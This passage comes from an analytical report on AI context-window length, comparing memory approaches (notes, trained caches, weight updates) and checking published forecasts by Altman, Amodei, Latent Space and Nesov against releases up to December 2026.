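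Separately trained caches also interfered with one another. Hardalov and colleagues made one cache for each of 20 patients' records. The model answered 73.6 percent of questions correctly with only the right patient's cache, but 26.0 percent with all 20. Training the caches together raised accuracy with all 20 to 77.8 percent. Eyuboglu and colleagues had found that separate caches could work together, but they combined only two at a time.

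Sparse memory finetuning stores new knowledge in the model itself. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which one layer looks up information in a million memory slots. For each new fact, they updated only the 500 slots that the model used most heavily for that fact relative to ordinary text. They aimed to leave slots with general knowledge unchanged.

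The researchers taught the model 1,000 facts and then tested it on unrelated questions, where its score fell by 11 percent. When they updated all the weights of a comparable model instead, the score fell by 89 percent, an example of catastrophic forgetting. With LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, the score fell by 71 percent.

This is a large improvement, but a year of work involves many more than a thousand facts. If the updates did not overlap, learning those thousand facts would change half of the million slots. A larger memory could hold more, and *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes how to add memory layers to a model after its original training. Neither experiment shows that the method can teach a complicated skill.

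### What AI companies have deployed

The main AI products come closest to continual learning by storing notes. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported in January 2026 that companies freeze the weights of their leading models before release. Claude appears to remember a user because it saves information in a separate database and looks it up later. The gains on Epoch AI's board game also came from notes and compaction.

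Google lets business customers train LoRA weights that change how a Gemini model behaves for their company. The customer has to assemble the data and run the training, so the model does not learn by itself from each day's work. Google's researchers have also built experimental models that update part of their memory as they read. One of them, HOPE, has at most 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the approach behind HOPE probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less".

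### Recall, cost, forgetting and deletion

| Route | Exact recall | Memory per user | Forgetting | Inspection and deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the window | best | grows with every token | none until the window is full | easy to read and delete |
| Notes | only what the model wrote down | small | loses whatever the notes omit | easy to read and edit |
| Trained cache | good for prose, poor for dense tables | often 10 to 100 times less than a full cache | leaves the model's weights unchanged | unreadable, but removable |
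| Updated weights | very poor in TTT-E2E | fixed | can damage earlier knowledge | hard to read or delete selectively |

Updated weights would take less memory per user than a full cache once histories become long. In a 760-million-parameter version of TTT-E2E, 88 million weights are updated, or 12 percent of the model. The same share of a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 16 gigabytes per user, as much as Llama 3.1 70B's cache for 50,000 tokens. Users with shorter conversations would be more expensive to serve, because each would need a separate copy of weights that they now share.

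Deleting data is a serious problem when a model learns by updating its weights. Suppose a customer asks a company to erase a message from March. The company can find and remove the text if it is stored in a full history or notes. But once the model's weights have been updated on the message, it may have influenced every later update. The safest remedy would be to go back to a copy of the model saved before the message and repeat all the later learning without it, but that requires the company to keep the original record. A trained cache is easier to manage if each document has its own. If one cache covers a whole collection, removing a document means retraining that cache.

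Updating a model's weights also complicates safety testing. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, warned that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid if a model keeps learning. Text in a window can change a model's behaviour too, but the company can inspect that text and start again without it. These risks may keep companies using notes even after weight updates work well.

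### What each route implies for window length

Keeping the whole record in the window would require the most growth. A person's year of text and speech would fit in about 35 million tokens, and companies could probably build windows that long for valuable jobs. A record with frequent screen images would need billions of tokens, and some form of compression would almost certainly be cheaper.

Notes require the least growth in the context window. The window has to hold only the current task, the notes and any documents the agent looks up, and a million tokens may be enough for many jobs. Notes are also already used in products and easy to correct, and models are learning to write better ones. For these reasons, notes are at present the strongest alternative to much longer windows. However, they may leave out details the model needs later, because it cannot know in advance which ones will matter.

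Trained caches would reduce demand for long windows most for material that rarely changes, such as textbooks and manuals. For recent work, an agent would still need an ordinary window until it had time to train a new cache. Epoch AI suggests that models could use idle time to process recent experience in this way. A model with a window large enough for a day's work could then build up a memory that covers several years.

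Weight updates would replace long windows only for knowledge that does not require exact recall. Even then, the two can work together. In one experiment at 8,000 tokens, adding weight updates through TTT-E2E improved the predictions of a model that already had full attention, so the updates provided something attention did not. Tandon and colleagues expect the weights to serve as long-term memory and the attention window as short-term memory.

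Longer windows and learning after deployment therefore complement each other up to roughly the length of the current task, and increasingly compete beyond it. If learning in weights or caches becomes reliable, companies will have less reason to build windows of hundreds of millions of tokens. If it does not, and notes keep losing important details, companies will still have a reason to build windows well beyond a million tokens, so that the full record of a job fits.

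## Published forecasts and the record so far

The forecast from the newsletter Latent Space fits the releases best so far. In March 2026 it bet that context windows would not rise meaningfully above a million tokens within two years, and nine months later the flagship windows were still at that length. But the bet has 15 months left to run, and the two company heads who expect much longer windows gave no date by which their forecasts could be proved wrong.

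| Forecaster | Date | Claim | When it can be judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI hardware | 2025 | 15-million-token windows become practical as racks gain memory | first signs in 2026, then 2028 to 2029 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2026 | windows 100 times longer | no date |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | February 2026 | longer windows need only engineering | no date |
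| Latent Space | March 2026 | no meaningful rise above a million tokens | March 2028 |

### Altman's hundredfold increase

At the end of a question-and-answer session with developers in late January 2026, Altman asked them to assume a model 100 times stronger than the current one, with 100 times the context length, 100 times the speed and a hundredth of the cost. He said OpenAI would get there, and asked what they wanted it to build. Wallstreetcn's *We really messed up"! Ultraman rarely live-streams "reflection* (2026) contains a full transcript, which calls him "Ultraman" because it was translated back from Chinese.

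He did not say when. The only hundredfold change he gave a date for was in cost. Stellar Moments' *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman* (2026), an English summary, reports his forecast that GPT-5.2-level intelligence would cost at least 100 times less by the end of 2027.

Altman also did not say which context window he was multiplying. OpenAI's flagship at the time, GPT-5.2, accepted 400,000 tokens, so a hundredfold increase would give 40 million. If he meant the weaker GPT-4.1, which accepted a million, the increase would give 100 million.

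OpenAI's flagship window has grown 2.6-fold since the session, about a fifth of the way to a hundredfold increase on a logarithmic scale. Nearly all of that growth came within weeks. In mid-March Latent Space noted that OpenAI had made a million-token window generally available the week before, and its flagship windows have stayed close to that length since. To reach 40 million tokens by the end of 2027, the window would have to grow about 29-fold a year, almost exactly the rate Epoch AI found for 2023 to 2025.

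Altman made the remark while encouraging developers to plan products around OpenAI's future models, so he had a commercial reason to describe those models generously. Developers at the session asked about lower costs and better memory between conversations. Altman added that more and more customers wanted faster answers, even at a higher price. Longer context windows make answers slower and more expensive.

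*OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman*, an account from 2023, reports that Altman considered context windows of up to a million tokens plausible in the near future, and lists them before the plans for 2024. OpenAI's longest window at the end of 2023 was 128,000 tokens. The company first offered a million with GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and its flagship models did not reach that length until March 2026, so the forecast was more than two years early for its best models.

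### Amodei on training and serving

Amodei made his claim in reply to a sceptical question from Patel in their February 2026 interview. Patel said that windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 and had stayed in roughly the same range since. He added that people saw models get worse on much longer inputs, and asked why Amodei expected windows of 10 million or 100 million tokens to work. Amodei answered that this was "an engineering and inference problem" and not a research problem.

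Amodei used "inference" to mean running the finished model for customers. The operator has to keep the whole KV cache in GPU memory and move it around, which he called difficult. He said he no longer followed the details at that level.

Amodei attributed the loss of quality to a gap between the length at which a company trains a model and the length at which it serves it. If a company trains a model on sequences of up to 200,000 tokens but sells it with a window of a million, the model may handle the last 800,000 tokens poorly because it was never trained on inputs that long. He said a company might still offer the longer window, since it is "better than nothing". On this account, models fail on long inputs because they had too little training at those lengths, which the company could correct.

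Results since then partly support him. Subquadratic trained SubQ Savant on sequences of several million tokens, and the model did well on retrieval tests at four million. GPT-6 Astra's MRCR score shows that good recall near a million tokens is possible.

But training length cannot be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues' vision-language model worked well at about four times its training length. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored far lower on MRCR than its predecessor, which had the same window, perhaps because it reasoned less before answering. Outsiders cannot easily separate the effect of training length from other causes in flagship models, because the leading laboratories seldom publish their training lengths.

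Patel also suggested that training on longer sequences would leave a company with fewer examples for the same amount of computation, but he moved on before Amodei could answer. The objection is weak at a million tokens but would be serious at 100 million with dense attention. A company would then need a different form of attention, and it is debatable whether inventing one counts as engineering or research.

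Amodei named no length and no year, so the releases can't prove him wrong. Anthropic's flagships have had a window of a million tokens since early 2026, so the company has not acted on the claim yet. His forecast about continual learning gave a range of one to two years, which ends in February 2028. That forecast could come true without longer windows if Anthropic solved continual learning with notes or weight updates.

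Like Altman, he benefits if customers and investors expect rapid progress. He told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and that the company had to decide a year or two ahead how much computing capacity to buy.

### The Latent Space bet

In its issue for 12 and 13 March 2026, as Anthropic made its million-token window generally available, the newsletter Latent Space predicted that context windows would "not meaningfully go higher than 1M in the next 2 years". It argued that windows had grown less than tenfold since Google reached a million tokens in early 2024, more slowly than models had improved in cost, speed or quality. It expected this to continue because of the memory shortage. It also said it would "take the under" on Altman's prediction of a hundredfold increase, meaning that it expected a smaller one.

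The newsletter's author, who goes by swyx, had gone further on the podcast, saying that context windows would not reach 100 million tokens and that "this is it for like five years, 10 years pretty much". That would extend the plateau to somewhere between 2031 and 2036. His guest, Doug O'Laughlin, replied "probably".

SK hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030, which would roughly cover the five-year plateau in the bet. The ten-year plateau in the longer forecast would outlast the shortage by five years, so it would need another cause, such as weak demand or a cheaper way for models to retain information.

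By December 2026 the bet was well ahead. Flagship windows were still at about a million tokens, and new entrants had stopped there too. TestingCatalog's *Aleph Alpha releases open-weight Kolibri with 1M context* (2026) describes a German-English model from October with a million-token window, although the model uses only 3.46 billion of its 78.1 billion parameters for each token and should be relatively cheap to run.

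Nine months without growth are still weak evidence about the next fifteen. A forecast that Anthropic would stay at its earlier limit of 200,000 tokens would have looked right until the limit rose.

O'Laughlin thought companies might start to ration context in 2027, but OpenAI has recently expanded it for programmers. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布GPT-6.1 Sol默认上下文长度从272k提升至500k* (2026) reports that in October the company raised the default window for GPT-6.1 Sol in its programming tool Codex from 272,000 tokens to 500,000. Subscribers do not pay extra for the longer inputs.

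Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said the change would make compaction much less frequent and that the company would keep raising the limit, but he gave no figure or date. Users could already choose up to a million tokens, so further increases might only bring the default closer to the existing maximum, which would not affect the bet. According to IT之家, OpenAI found in tests that 500,000 tokens gave nearly all users the best balance of experience and performance. If half the available window suits most programmers, OpenAI has little reason to hurry beyond a million.

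The bet was also a way to attract readers. Latent Space named no stake or opponent and did not say how large an increase would be "meaningful".

### Whether longer windows from small companies count

Latent Space's bet is probably about the context windows of flagship models, since the March issue compares OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Taken literally, the bet was already lost when it was made, because Llama 4 Scout had accepted ten million tokens for eleven months and Google had sold a two-million-token flagship in 2024. The author must have known that longer windows existed, because an earlier Latent Space episode had discussed models with four-million-token windows and noted that performance seemed to drop sharply at about that length.

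On that reading, SubQ Savant's four-million-token context window does not count against the forecast, because Subquadratic itself compares the model to Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models in intelligence and to the smaller Haiku models in cost, not to the strongest models available.

The ten-million-token example is weaker still. Mirendil (2026), a start-up that builds AI research tools, announced in November that its model Fern could hold up to ten million tokens, "enough for days of an agent's work". One researcher working with AI agents had trained the underlying model using less than $10 million of computing. But EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026) reported the next day that access to Fern was still "coming soon". Fern does not count as a release until customers can use it. Mirendil also described the model while announcing a billion-dollar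 funding round, which gave it an incentive to cite a large number.

In *100M Token Context Windows* (2024), the start-up Magic presented LTM-2-mini, a model with a window of 100 million tokens. Magic calculated that the KV cache for one such window would fill 638 NVIDIA H100 GPUs with Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's series, but only a small fraction of one with LTM-2-mini. When tested on following chains of random strings, the model had a recall of between 85 and 95 percent at 100 million tokens. More than two years later, the largest window of any released model is still about ten million tokens.

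xAI's Grok 4.20 is a harder case, because xAI is a large developer and the model accepts two million tokens. However, that only matches what Google offered in 2024, so it is hard to call it growth. A clear rule would be that Latent Space loses if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google sells a flagship with at least two million tokens before mid-March 2028.

Savant does count against part of the reasoning behind the bet. On the podcast, swyx said that the lack of memory meant windows could not even double, yet a start-up now sells a window four times the flagship length at a low price. The shortage therefore does not stop a company from selling such a window, though the world may still not have enough memory to give one to hundreds of millions of people.

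### Nesov's hardware argument

Nesov started from an earlier suggestion by Amodei that in-context learning might be enough for continual learning, so his argument is not independent support for Amodei's view. He calculated how much text a model would need to learn a job:

500 days × 30,000 tokens a day = 15 million tokens

He thought this was more than enough for a new worker to learn the job well, provided the work was mostly text. The window would hold the model's notes on its own work, in files like those chatbots already use as memory but much longer. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers could then teach the model to use these notes.

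The daily figure is low for an AI agent. Epoch AI puts a person's reading and thinking together at 100,000 tokens a day, which would fill a 15-million-token window in 150 days. An agent that writes 100 tokens a second would fill it in about five working days, which agrees with Mirendil's description of ten million tokens as days of work. Nesov's plan therefore depends on the model keeping only selected observations.

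He based his dates on the memory in NVIDIA's racks. Most models in 2025 still ran on servers with about one terabyte of high-bandwidth memory. The GB200 rack, with about 14 terabytes, made very long windows more feasible, and he expected racks with 147 terabytes to reach data centres in 2028. Companies might have models ready for those racks by then, and could release models trained on them in 2029.

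At Llama 3.1 70B's cache size per token, 15 million tokens take 4.9 terabytes. The table shows how many users with full context windows would fit, not counting working memory.

| System | High-bandwidth memory | Users with 15 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Typical server in 2025 | about 1 TB | 0 |
| GB200 rack | 13.4 TB | 2 |
| Vera Rubin rack | 20.7 TB | 4 |
| Kyber rack, as Nesov expected | 147 TB | 29 |
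| Kyber rack, 192 GB per GPU | 27.6 TB | 5 |

The last row shows the main threat to Nesov's timetable. If NVIDIA cuts the memory of each GPU to 192 gigabytes because of the shortage, the rack will hold less than a fifth of what he assumed. A more compact cache could make up for this. With DeepSeek-V3's design, even a GB200 rack would have room for about a dozen such windows. But racks of that size have been in use for some time and flagship windows have not passed a million tokens, so having enough memory for a few users was evidently not enough reason to offer longer windows.

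Nesov also expected that if usable length failed to improve, the first public signs of failure would appear in 2026. Usable length did improve, from about 8,000 tokens to about a million on eight-needle MRCR, so his argument passed this first test. The test was lenient, because he named no benchmark or threshold, and a million tokens is a fifteenth of the length he had in mind.

Needle tests are also the wrong measure for his purpose, because he argued that the model would need to retain skills, as a person does from a book read a year ago, rather than remember the words. Tests of learning within the window are less encouraging. On Continual Learning Bench, the best system achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement. If today's flagship models did no better, that would be the kind of negative sign Nesov described.

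### Where the forecasters disagree

The forecasts disagree partly because they refer to different quantities. The next table shows when a flagship window of 1.05 million tokens in December 2026 would pass three lengths at different growth rates. Two million tokens would decide the Latent Space bet, 15 million is Nesov's target, and 40 million is the lower reading of Altman's.

| Growth per year | Basis | 2 million | 15 million | 40 million |
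|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-fold | Epoch AI's fit for 2023 to 2025 | early 2027 | late 2027 | early 2028 |
| 3-fold | long-run average since 2018 | mid-2027 | 2029 | 2030 |
| 2-fold | Rickard's yearly doubling | late 2027 | 2030 | 2032 |
| 1.5-fold | three leading laboratories since May 2024 | mid-2028 | 2033 | 2035 |

The bet depends on a fairly small difference in growth rate. Latent Space would lose if context windows grew steadily by more than about 1.7-fold a year, and would win if they kept growing at the rate of the past two and a half years. Even if Latent Space wins, Altman could still be right in the 2030s. The author's five-to-ten-year remark is different, because even growth of 1.5-fold a year would take flagship models to about five million tokens by the end of 2030.

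Epoch AI's essay on very long contexts is the most optimistic of these sources. Epoch AI wrote that the largest implications of such contexts could arrive very soon even if growth continued at "a fraction of this pace". How soon depends on the fraction. If windows grew threefold a year, a tenth of the fitted growth factor, they would reach in 2030 the roughly 40 million tokens that Epoch AI considers enough for months of text and speech. They would reach the ten billion tokens it also discusses in about 2035.

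The forecasters also mean different things by a longer window. Latent Space and Altman meant the stated length, while Nesov's argument depends on the length at which the model actually learns. Amodei's distinction between training and serving explains how the two can differ. A company could end the plateau by selling a ten-million-token window on a model trained at one million. Latent Space would then lose its bet, but the new window would not support Nesov's argument.

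Amodei and Latent Space reach different conclusions about supply, but both say the obstacle is the memory needed to serve customers. Amodei thinks engineers can work on the problem, while Latent Space attributes it to a chip shortage that they cannot fix. Compact caches and sparse attention suggest Amodei is right about customers who will pay. For everyone else, Latent Space's view is better supported because the memory factories are sold out.

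None of the four gave much weight to the possibility that customers don't want more than a million tokens. If that is why flagship windows have stopped growing, Latent Space could win its bet for the wrong reason, and the plateau could outlast the memory shortage. If supply is the limit, companies should lengthen their flagship windows soon after memory becomes cheaper. If demand is the limit, they will use the extra memory to serve more people at the same length.
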